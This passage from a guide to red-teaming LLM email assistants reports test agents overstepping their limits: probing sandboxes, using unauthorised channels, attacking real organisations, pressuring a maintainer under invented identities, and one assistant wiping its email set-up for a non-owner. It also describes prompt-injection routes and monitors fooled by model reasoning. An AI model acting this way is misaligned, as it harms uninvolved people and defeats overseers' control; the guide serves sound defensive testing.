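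The agents also spread an error. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret data for any task, but they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check. Agents told newcomers about it, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it.

A test of one agent could not have shown the recruiting, the division of work or the spread of this false belief. METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results alone, partly because a lone agent gains nothing from an experiment that ruins its run. OpenAI adds that agents can combine weaknesses into a route that isn't apparent from assessing each one separately. But the agents never found a general way to trick the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR says it is hard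 to tell how much cooperation helped or distracted them.

OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. A red team could have seen one contributing behavior, the probing, by giving a single agent an impossible task and plenty of time.

The agents also lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a later test, the company found that ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is OpenAI's own figure for one benchmark, but it is a good reason not to apply the incident's numbers directly to an office assistant.

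### Change over time

The behaviour behind the incident had developed over months. In May, an agent in training left a note in shared storage asking for a missing file, and other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI later concluded that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply, so a test early in that run would have underestimated the danger.

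A deployed system also changes. The provider may replace the model, and new versions aren't always safer, as Franco's jailbreak results showed. Some agents can change themselves. The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite their own operating instructions, so one tested on Monday might behave differently by Friday without any software update.

The data changes partly because of what the assistants do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a loop in which data leads through a model and an agent to an action, which creates new data. For example, an assistant might wrongly write in meeting notes that a contract ends in June. Three months later, another assistant finds the notes and treats the date as fact. To test for this, the company can ask the same 50 questions every month, once with the normal document store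 and once with everything the assistants wrote removed. If the two sets of answers increasingly differ, the assistants' writing is changing the answers, and someone should check which version is right.

### Approving without reading

Employees' habits change too, and someone who gets 30 approval requests a day may stop reading them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, she will get a harmful one about once every 33 working days.

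Together, the 400 employees receive 12 harmful requests a day. If everyone reads carefully and catches 90% of them, about one gets through. If half the employees have stopped reading, between six and seven get through, even though the assistant still asks for permission as it should. This failure appears only after people and assistants have worked together for weeks, so the same employees might catch nearly every harmful request in a half-hour test.

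Planting harmful requests in a single day's work is therefore not enough. The tester might tell volunteers that some requests will be tests, then spread those tests over a month. She records how long the volunteers spend on each request and whether they open the attachment, and compares the first week with the last. The volunteers will probably read more carefully than usual because they know about the test. The company can also reduce the number of requests by letting the assistant take easily reversible steps without asking.

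Requiring approval doesn't protect a system if the assistant asks the wrong person. A researcher asked Ash, an assistant she didn't own, to delete an email. Ash had no tool for this, so it suggested resetting its whole email account and asked her to confirm. She agreed, and Ash wiped its email set-up, which its owner had to reinstall. The email was still on the provider's server.

### Testing the whole system

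In a simulation, the tester runs many assistants in a closed copy of the company, with language models playing the employees and suppliers. She can speed up the clock and remove one part at a time to see which parts a failure depends on. If 400 assistants each handle 50 messages a day, reading 5,000 tokens and writing 300 per message, each simulated day costs $260 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A run of 20 working days would cost $5,200, and ten such runs would cost $52,000, not including the cost of studying the logs. Simulated employees don't get bored, so a simulation is a poor way to study careless approval.

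A staged trial gives the assistant to real employees, perhaps 10 at first, then 50, then all 400. It is more realistic but can miss failures that appear only in a large group. If 2% of assistants obey a message, one that obeys in the 10-person pilot can reach only nine others and will mislead fewer than 0.2 of them on average. The message would die out in the pilot but could spread through the full company.

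Long runs can catch slow failures. Someone who watched the nine-day loop for an afternoon would probably have taken it for an ordinary conversation. But conditions are hard to keep constant during a long run. During the two-week study in *Agents of Chaos*, scheduled tasks often failed, people had to restart them, and the researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through.

Results are also hard to repeat. If each step has a 1% chance of turning out differently, a second run of 100 steps will match the first only about 37% of the time. A group of assistants may take thousands of steps. The tester should therefore repeat the whole run several times and report how many runs showed the pattern. METR couldn't do this for the Hugging Face incident because it had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had shut down.

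METR spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI in six days just to study the records. It relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, although it considers these agents often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that testing before release can't catch every problem, so monitoring has to continue afterwards. The company could look for long threads with no human participants, the same unusual sentence in many mailboxes, and approvals that take less than a second. OpenAI also recommends continuously attacking a system's controls with red-team agents, because seemingly unrelated changes can together create a security gap.

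Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that OpenAI missed. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the board was. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the events leading to the attack began the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

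The company can set some limits in advance so that it doesn't depend on someone's judgement in the middle of the night. For example, the mail server could hold any thread that reaches 20 messages between assistants until a person has read it.

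## How wide the scope should be

Testing the email assistant at all five levels could take months, so the company may wonder whether testing only the model is enough. There are three reasons to test the whole system: attackers take the easiest path, safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, and the harm depends on where people use the system. All three are sound, but each is open to an objection that gives the company a reason to test the model as well.

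### Attackers take the easiest path

Microsoft's testers combined reconnaissance, injection and code execution in one attack. They discovered an application's internal functions, had the model write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract user data. They wrote all the injections by hand.

The early steps look minor on their own, since a list of function names harms nobody and a script does nothing until something runs it. A team testing only the model might have noted the function names without pursuing them, while a team testing only the software would have had no reason to expect the model to write the script. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't name the product or say how often the attack worked, so the case shows that such routes exist but not how common they are. They also cite a study of 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. The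 attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching logos.

The strongest objection is that one model may serve thousands of products, so improving it protects all of them, while a company that repairs its own plugin protects only itself. Wang, Knight and colleagues acknowledge in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) that a single general jailbreak can make many products vulnerable. Model-level improvements can also spread further than expected. Microsoft did the later training of its Phi-3.5 models, including safety training, only in English, but their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

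An improved model can still be attacked. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Safety training makes that prompt harder to find, which makes every product that uses the model harder to attack, but attackers can then turn to whatever is easiest to exploit in each product. The provider should therefore test the model thoroughly once, and each deployer should spend most of its effort testing what it has added.

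### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, compare a model connected to a web browser or payment system to household cleaners that are safe alone but dangerous when mixed. They also cite research on attackers who combine models that are each safe. For example, an attacker could complete a harmful task that neither model would complete alone by getting harmless technical help from a capable model that refuses harmful requests, then having a less capable model with weaker safeguards do the rest.

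Combined safeguards can also protect less than their separate test results suggest. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter blocks 90% of them. If their failures are independent, 1% of the requests get through. If the filter misses the same 10% that the model fails to refuse, all of those get through and the filter adds no protection. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend testing each safeguard both separately and in conditions like those of the real product.

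However, a model can cause some harms without any surrounding system. If it gives someone a working method for making a nerve agent, it doesn't matter which plugins the product has. Testing the model alone can find this failure more directly than a month-long simulation of office work. Wang and colleagues agree that refusing an individual request matters most when one answer could be catastrophic. With an openly released model, the developer doesn't control the surrounding system, and anyone who has the model can usually remove its refusals with a little further training.

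The best argument for keeping model-level tests is that they may help testers imitate a cyberattacker, though they measure only part of the danger. CSET points out that how much a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's expertise, how they use the model and the network they are attacking. Testing the model alone leaves out the network.

### Where people use the system

A judge who sees only a model's output can't tell whether it is acceptable when that depends on who is using the model and where. A novelist may want a violent scene that would be unacceptable from a maths tutor for children. It is helpful for an agent to save a password in the browser on a personal computer, but careless on one in a public library. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested the model without considering where people would use it.

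But if harm depends so much on the setting, findings about one deployment may not apply much to another, and they soon go out of date. The company's tests cover its own files, permissions and plugins, and a new plugin next month could make some of the results obsolete. CSET describes red-teaming results as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". A model benchmark at least lets other people compare products.

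Model-level results also go out of date, because providers update their models. How long a finding stays valid depends on its cause. The wording of a jailbreak may stop working within a week, but if the email assistant's sending function accepts any address, it will keep doing so until someone changes the code, however often the model is updated.

A test may also be useful elsewhere even if its result isn't, since another company can make the same direct call to its own sending function. CSET recommends repeating red-team exercises regularly or including them in an organisation's normal testing. A company can save money by repeating only the tests that a change affects. A single large system test is still poor value for a product that changes every week.

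### Scale's roadmap

Wang and colleagues distinguish between a model, a product and a system. The model is the trained neural network, and the product is an application built on it. The system also includes the users, the staff, the monitoring and everything else around the product. In the running example, it would include the 400 employees, their suppliers and whoever responds to security alerts.

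They want researchers to make three changes:

- Researchers should test against a product's safety specification, which defines what the product must and must not do. A vague category such as "financial misuse" could become a rule that the email assistant must never change a supplier's bank details.
- Researchers should imitate realistic attackers. This means more long conversations and fewer single prompts, because models trained to resist single prompts remain highly vulnerable over several turns. Attackers of a closed model should get a limited number of queries, since the provider may ban them. Attackers of an open model should be able to retrain it.
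- Researchers should test whether the system can detect and stop misuse that gets past the model. A red team would try to complete a harmful task without triggering the monitoring.

Testing the response to misuse is the roadmap's most useful addition. If a few users send most of the harmful requests, banning them prevents much of the harm even if the model sometimes complies. Developers can also add new safeguards once monitoring reveals a new attack. But these measures come too late if a single answer or leaked contract does the damage.

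The specification is the weak point because the company selling the product usually writes it. Wang and colleagues observe that a company may benefit from an addictive product that is unhealthy for vulnerable users. Such a product could pass every test against a specification that doesn't mention addiction. Wang and colleagues therefore also ask testers to look for harms outside the specification. They concede that testing each product against its own policy may miss risks to society as a whole, and that catching those risks would require a shared standard of harm that people may not agree on.

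The roadmap also gives "abstract social biases" a lower priority. That is reasonable for bias tests that aren't connected to any use, but bias can be a concrete product failure. If the email assistant writes colder replies to customers with foreign surnames, the company has a problem even if its specification doesn't mention surnames.

### Macro-level and micro-level red teaming

Wang and colleagues extend testing to the product's surroundings, while Majumdar and colleagues extend it over time. Majumdar and colleagues' micro-level red teaming examines the model's limits, behaviour in unusual cases and inherent risks. Their macro-level red teaming follows the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

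A macro-level team would ask questions that prompt testing would not answer. At inception, it might ask whether employees need an assistant that sends mail or only one that drafts it. During maintenance, it might check whether security staff get so many false alarms that they ignore a real one. At retirement, it would ask who deletes the search index, which still holds copies of confidential mail, and which office routines will fail without the assistant.

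Majumdar and colleagues want the results at each level to guide work at the other. For example, if model testers find that the assistant often obeys instructions in invoices, the company might reconsider giving it to the accounts department. If the macro-level team learns that many suppliers write in Polish, the model testers should add Polish prompts. A further "meta-level" covers coordinating this work and the risks that arise when the parts interact.

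The proposal offers little help with dividing a limited budget among seven stages. Majumdar and colleagues also acknowledge that it would require organisational changes and new tools, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI. Still, the earliest stage takes little money. In an hour's discussion before development, the company could decide to leave out the sending function and so avoid paying to test it.

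### Is red teaming theatre?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They acknowledged, however, that companies might use red teaming effectively in private. In all six exercises they studied, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

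Feffer and colleagues were mainly concerned with what happened after the exercises. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and it was often unclear whether the developers had fixed it. The researchers warned that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as reassurance without saying what it found. Conflicting interests may keep an in-house team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who would recommend it often have no power to enforce it.

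A developer may repair the faults that red teaming finds before releasing a model, so the release doesn't prove that the exercise was only for show. But outsiders often couldn't tell whether the faults had been repaired. The six cases also date from 2023 or earlier. Feffer and colleagues proposed questions for future exercises, including how much risk is acceptable, who will make the repairs and how to tell whether the repairs work.

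Researchers have since answered part of the charge. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged the scepticism and responded with case studies, including one on the outdated video component, which the developers updated and isolated. Majumdar and colleagues agreed with the critics that red teaming without a process for tracking and checking repairs is "merely a performative exercise". Three of the five researchers who made the charge later joined Sinha and colleagues in proposing formal rules and mutual accountability, so they evidently thought the practice was worth reforming.

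*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls red teaming "empirically effective at identifying vulnerabilities", but says it sometimes misses them and is especially hard with multiple agents. This supports the claim that red teams find faults, but doesn't show whether anyone fixes them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods differ between providers and that the details often stay private. However, it cites Feffer and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent evidence that little has changed.

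A wider scope doesn't address the criticism that red teaming is done for show, and it could make that easier to do. A company could claim to have examined a system from inception to retirement without reporting any results. A narrow test would be harder to fake if a decision depended on its result, such as a rule that the email assistant can't launch until its sending function rejects unknown addresses.

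### What the provider and deployer can each fix

Neither the provider nor the company deploying the email assistant can test everything alone.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The model's training and internal numbers, and often misuse across many customers | Its own files, permissions, users and logs |
| What it can fix | The model and the provider's own filters | The system prompt, retrieval, plugins, permissions and approval rules |
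| What it usually can't see | What each customer has connected to the model | How the model was trained, and attacks on other customers |

The provider is better placed to test for general jailbreaks and dangerous technical advice. The company is better placed to find out whether an intern can read the finance director's mail. Several problems fall between them:

- The provider may assume that customers restrict their plugins, while the company assumes that the model ignores hidden instructions. If both are wrong, a contract can leak and each can blame the other.
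- The provider can test a new version of the model, but not with this company's plugins. The company can run that test only if it knows about the update.
- If all 400 employees use the model through one account, the provider may notice harmful requests without knowing who sent them. The company can identify the employee but can't see that other customers are receiving the same attack.
- The company may find a weakness in the model that affects thousands of other customers, but have no obvious way to warn them.

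Majumdar and colleagues suggest disclosure centres that would send reports of flaws to everyone affected. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. They also want legal protection for researchers who follow the rules in good faith. Until such centres are common, the company using a model can ask the provider for advance notice of model changes, a contact for reporting flaws and a summary of the tests the provider has done. It needs similar arrangements with plugin suppliers.

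### The EU's testing duty

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required providers to conduct and document "adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025. The duty applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models and significantly affects the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

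The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Drafters of the EU's Code of Practice said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations.

A company that only deploys the email assistant therefore has no testing duty under Article 55. The Act's definition of "provider" includes an organisation that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If the company put its own brand on the assistant, it might count as the provider of that system, but this wouldn't make it the provider of the underlying model. The company may still have duties under other parts of the Act, which regulate high-risk uses such as screening job applicants.

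The duty covers more than typing prompts into a bare model. Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from the model's development, marketing or use. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that its safety chapter is for providers of these models "and not AI systems", but includes a principle of assessing risks in context. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must match their evaluations to the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, for example by giving the model tools.

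A provider might therefore test its model with a mail tool, but it wouldn't have to test this company's mail tool. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), providers must also give information and documentation to businesses that build on their models, with an exception for free open-source models. These documents can help the company plan its tests, but they can't show whether its own permissions are safe.

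### Choosing a scope

The company can choose a scope by considering the system's access (what it can read and change), its autonomy (what it can do before a person checks) and the consequences of a failure (how much harm it could cause and whether anyone could undo the harm).

Every system needs some prompt-level testing. A system that reads material the user didn't write also needs pipeline tests, and one that can call tools needs plugin tests. A system that chooses its own next steps needs agent tests. If a system exchanges messages with other agents, or many people rely on its work without checking it, the team should also test system dynamics. The possible consequences of a failure determine how many attempts and how much expert time each level deserves.

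A text summariser might turn a pasted document into one paragraph and have no tools, memory or access to other files. The team should check whether it invents facts, leaves out important ones or obeys instructions hidden in the document. The team should also check whether the display loads outside images, because those requests could leak the text. If the summariser is used for meeting notes, this testing might take a few days.

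If a hospital used the same summariser for patient records, the summariser's access and autonomy would be unchanged, but a summary that left out an allergy could kill someone. The hospital would need doctors to check many summaries. It still wouldn't need plugin tests, because the summariser has no plugins.

Because the email assistant reads confidential files and mail from strangers, chooses its own steps and can send a contract that nobody can recall, it needs testing at all five levels, though not all at once. The company can rely on the provider's tests for weapons advice and start with its own document permissions and sending function, where a flaw could leak a contract even if the model behaves well. It should then test the assistant on whole tasks. Large simulations can wait until the company plans to expand beyond a small pilot, but it should check for endless email exchanges before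 any assistant writes to a supplier's assistant.

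## Planning a first engagement

A small team might spend ten working days on a first engagement with the email assistant. Before the first attack, the team has to decide which harms to look for, what they may access or change, and how to keep the test from affecting real people.

### Published procedures

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* divides an engagement into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes them:

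1. In planning and scoping, the team sets its objectives, finds people with the right skills and agrees the rules of engagement.
2. In reconnaissance and fingerprinting, it gathers information about the target. For example, the way a system refuses requests may reveal which family of models it uses.
3. In surface mapping, it charts every point where someone could reach or influence the system.
4. In exploitation, it carries out the attacks.
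5. In persistence and escalation, it checks whether an attack outlasts the session, and whether it can lead to actions that the system should never take.
6. In post-exploitation and impact, it works out which data leaked and how far the damage could spread.
7. In evaluation and reporting, it scores the results and explains them to managers and engineers.
8. In post-engagement and remediation, it turns successful attacks into repeatable tests and monitoring rules.

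OWASP lists the manual as version 1.0. That version was open for public comment in July 2026, so a team should check for a later edition.

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, describes red teaming in only four steps. A firm forms a team and sets objectives, enters attack prompts into the model, analyses the outputs, then acts on the findings and perhaps publishes them. In Ofcom's example, a social media platform adds a chatbot that produces images and sound, and wants to know whether the chatbot could show pornography to children. The platform studies past incidents and asks civil society groups how children come across such material, then bases its prompts on what it learns. If misspelt prompts get past the filter, the platform improves the filter.

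Ofcom's second step consists only of typing prompts, so a team that followed its advice exactly would never call the email assistant's sending tool directly. Ofcom is more useful on the last step, where it advises firms to keep the option of cancelling a launch.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has 15 steps, and the first five come before anyone plans an attack. The company decides to launch the exercise, finds a budget, plans the work, prepares a test environment and confirms whom to alert if something goes wrong. The testers then write scenarios, try individual prompts and test the entire system. The last five steps cover analysis, reporting, improvements and follow-up.

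The procedures mostly agree on the order of the work. A small team could combine them like this:

1. Name the worst harms, and the person who can delay the launch.
2. Draw the system, including its data, tools, permissions and users.
3. Work back from each harm to a way it could happen, and choose three or four test goals.
4. Sign the rules of engagement.
5. Build the test environment and check that nothing can leave it.
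6. Test the parts, then whole tasks.
7. Work out how much harm each successful attack could do, including in later sessions.
8. Report the findings, repair the faults and test again.

This sequence has no separate reconnaissance phase because testers who work for the company can ask the developers for most of the information an attacker would have to discover.

### Working back from harm

Microsoft's AI red team describes an attack in five parts. The system is the application under test. The actor is the person the tester imitates, who may be an attacker or an ordinary user. The tactics are the methods the actor uses, the weakness is the flaw that lets those methods work, and the impact is the harm that results.

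Starting with the impact makes the team less likely to spend days on an attack that harms nobody. A newcomer would probably fill in the tactics first, since jailbreaks are easy to find online.

Suppose the company's worst fear is that a confidential contract reaches a competitor. The team first lists the ways the assistant could leak it, such as emailing it, copying it into a calendar entry, saving it in a shared folder or exposing it through an image in a displayed reply. The team then asks who could cause this. A stranger has no account and can only send mail or documents, so the attack has to begin with something the assistant reads. For the contract to leave by email, retrieval must put the stranger's message and the contract into the same context window, the model must follow the instruction in the message, and the sending tool must accept the stranger's address. The team can test each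 of these conditions separately.

The team does the same for three other harms:

| Impact | Actor | Part of the system | Tactics | Suspected weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contract reaches a competitor | A stranger who can only send email | Retrieval, model and sending tool | Indirect prompt injection | The tool accepts any address |
| An intern reads the finance director's mail | An employee with an ordinary account | Search index and mail-reading tool | Requests in the chat and direct calls to the tool | The tool uses a shared account |
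| The assistant cancels a medical appointment | An employee in a hurry | Agent and calendar tool | None, only a vague request | The assistant can change entries without asking |
| An employee in distress gets harmful advice | An employee who confides in the assistant | Model and system prompt | None, only a long conversation | Nobody has defined a safe reply |

Sinha and colleagues recommend estimating the value of what an attacker could reach, and the likelihood of an attack, before the engagement begins. If a contract leak would cost $300,000 and has a 10% chance of happening in a year, the expected annual loss is $30,000. If an intern's snooping would cost $40,000 and has a 50% chance, the expected loss is $20,000. Unwanted calendar changes might cost only $200 each, but 100 of them a year would also cost $20,000, so they deserve about as much attention as the snooping.

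These figures are guesses, and a likelihood that is wrong by a factor of ten would change the order, so they are better for ruling out minor harms than for ranking the major ones. The company can't put a sensible price on harm to a distressed employee, but it includes that test because the harm could be severe. It leaves out the threatening letter because an employee could easily write one without the assistant.

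Sinha and colleagues also advise basing the imagined attackers on evidence about real ones and on the system's records. The company could start with the phishing emails it received last year, which show how much effort its attackers put in and which employees they target.

### A one-page scope

The team can now write the scope:

| Entry | Agreed content |
|---|---|
| System | The current version of the assistant, with its model, search index, calendar and mail tools |
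| Time and people | Ten working days, two testers |
| Goal 1 | Starting with one email from outside, get an invented sentence from a test contract to an outside address |
| Goal 2 | From an ordinary account, read a message in another test user's mailbox |
| Goal 3 | Using only ordinary requests, get the assistant to make a calendar change that the user didn't authorise |
| Goal 4 | As an employee in distress, get a reply that a psychologist judges harmful |
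| Not covered | Weapons advice, the provider's training data, and groups of assistants |
| Decision | The head of IT delays the launch if goal 1 or 2 succeeds and the fault remains |

Each goal states where the tester starts and what would count as success, so that the testers and the company don't disagree later about what the test was for. The scope also lists what the team won't test, because a manager who reads only "no serious findings" might otherwise assume the team tested everything.

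### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement turn the scope into permissions and limits. For the email assistant, they need to settle six matters:

- The testers use only test accounts and invented mail. If they come across a real person's data, they stop, keep no copy and tell the company.
- They may plant emails and documents, call the tools directly and spend up to $500 on automated attacks. They may not overload the service or try to deceive real employees.
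- They may not attack third-party services without those firms' consent. The company can't authorise an attack on the model provider's servers or on a plugin supplier's.
- They stop at once if a message leaves the test environment, if the budget runs out or if the named manager tells them to. If they find a fault that exposes real salaries today, they phone the manager instead of saving it for the report.
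- The company decides who will warn the provider or a plugin supplier about a flaw, how long that firm gets to repair it and when the testers may publish.
- The company gives the testers written permission and promises not to take action against them for work within the rules.

That promise protects them only from the company. Sinha and colleagues report that leading model providers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research. The company should therefore get the provider's written consent before anyone tries jailbreaks through its account. Some tests are illegal even with consent. Ofcom notes that making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so firms can't test directly whether a model will produce it.

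Sinha and colleagues pair the duties of the host organisation with those of the testers:

| Matter | Host | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Defines the scope, desired outcomes, priority threats and the evidence it wants, such as a report or demonstration | Advise from experience, put the host's goals first and follow the agreed rules and threat models |
| Legal protection | Gives reasonable protection to testing in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the limits |
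| Publication | Sets a disclosure policy and allows publication after a grace period | Report flaws according to the policy |
| Warning others affected | Establishes who coordinates the warnings, carries out its own part and keeps the testers informed | Coordinate the warnings if this is their job, and otherwise consider asking about progress |

The pairs work best when the host and the testers are separate organisations. In a small company, both may report to the same manager, who may also want the assistant to launch on time. In that case, someone outside the product team should sign for the host.

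The rules should name the person who checks that the test environment is sealed, because in several of the 2026 incidents described below, nobody had made sure it was. None of the pairs covers this check.

### Access, skills and care for testers

A tester with an outside view knows only what a user or a stranger could find out. This is realistic, but she may spend three days of a ten-day engagement discovering which tools the assistant has. With documentation, she gets that list on the first morning, along with the system prompt, a system diagram and the permissions. With the source code, she can also find a missing check that her attacks didn't expose, but reading code takes time and reveals little about the model.

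For a ten-day engagement, the company should probably give the tester the documentation and the source code of the tools that read and send mail. An attack may then look easier than it would be for a stranger if the tester used inside knowledge, such as the contract's exact title. She should record what she knew and repeat the attack without it. If the attack then fails, she should still report the weakness, since a former employee might know the title too.

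The Japan AI Safety Institute gives separate roles to the person who plans and conducts the attacks, the expert on the AI system and the manager responsible for that system. According to Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming*, OWASP's guide recommends including AI engineers, cybersecurity experts, and ethics or compliance specialists. Promptfoo also suggests including legal and public relations staff, citing Air Canada, which was held responsible for advice its chatbot gave a customer.

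Ofcom thinks even one person looking at a few harms can run a useful exercise. But one person is unlikely to know both mail servers and language models, so the company might choose two testers with different backgrounds and have a developer answer their questions for an hour a day.

Goal 4 also needs a psychologist. She describes safe and harmful replies before the test, so that the testers don't invent the standard after reading the results. After the test, she judges the doubtful replies. Her work might take two days.

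A tester may spend hours on goal 4 writing as someone in despair. Sinha and colleagues advise limiting testers' exposure to harmful content and providing recovery services. The company could ask for volunteers, keep sessions short, let anyone hand over the work without giving a reason and pay for a counsellor. A program can sort the replies so that people read fewer. Ofcom warns that both such programs and inexperienced reviewers misjudge content, so someone still has to read a sample.

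### Agents that reached real organisations

An agent with tools can affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. In 2026 this happened during cybersecurity tests by several leading developers, who had asked agents to break into mock systems.

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find a secret on a mock network. The prompts included a statement that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection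 open.

In four of the runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real one. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic found that nobody had properly checked the connection beforehand or watched the runs live, and that the prompts set no limits on where the agent could search. Careful planning could have closed these gaps. At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In their written reasoning, the models mostly described the real systems as part of the exercise.

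In September, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement. Its first search had missed records of a fourth incident, from January. It also concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had encouraged Anthropic by stopping on its own in the original incident, but it continued the attack in most replays. The models' behaviour was therefore part of the cause, although Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

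Other developers had similar failures. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. Google has confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a report quoted by Willison. Because one contractor's mistake can affect several clients, anyone hiring a testing company should ask how it checks its environments. Checking the settings isn't always enough. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, but OpenAI's agent reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability.

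The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, using invented identities to pressure a maintainer. A maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

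All the out-of-scope GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, went out of scope. One agent left instructions online that later agents found and used, so this rate isn't reliable for an agent starting without them.

UK AISI gives several causes. Some prompts wrongly implied that the agent couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, though agents also overstepped when they had the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. The behaviour began on 25 July, but staff learned of it only on 28 July, when a general security alarm went off, and stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. A team that reuses last year's test environment could make the same mistake.

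### Containing the email assistant

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the precautions it now expects from outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its models with reduced safeguards:

- They run tests without internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, they have the model look for gaps in the sandbox before the real tests begin.
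- They confirm that the agent can complete the task by permitted means.
- They state the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may suggest that everything within reach is simulated.
- They monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

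An office assistant is a milder case, since Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. A more likely accident with the email assistant is that the test mail server delivers 200 invented messages to real customers. Blocking the server from connecting to outside networks would prevent this too. The invented suppliers should also have email addresses at domains reserved for testing, which no real company can own.

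The advice to state the limits in the prompt is harder to apply here. If the testers add a warning to the system prompt, they are no longer testing the assistant that employees will use, and the altered version may behave better. They should rely on the network settings and live monitoring instead. The advice about solvable tasks does fit goal 3, because an assistant that finds Tuesday full can still ask the employee what to do.

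The monitor shouldn't depend only on the assistant's explanations. When Anthropic tried out monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the systems as simulated based on that reasoning. A simple rule is safer for the email assistant, such as ending the run whenever the assistant tries to contact an address that isn't on the test list.

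Before the first attack, a tester should log in to the test environment and send a message to her own outside account. If the message arrives, the environment can still reach outside systems, and the team isn't ready to start.

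## Running the tests, measuring and reporting

The two testers have a signed scope, a sealed test environment and ten working days. Every number from their engagement is invented, to show what such results look like and how to read them.

### Mapping and probing by hand

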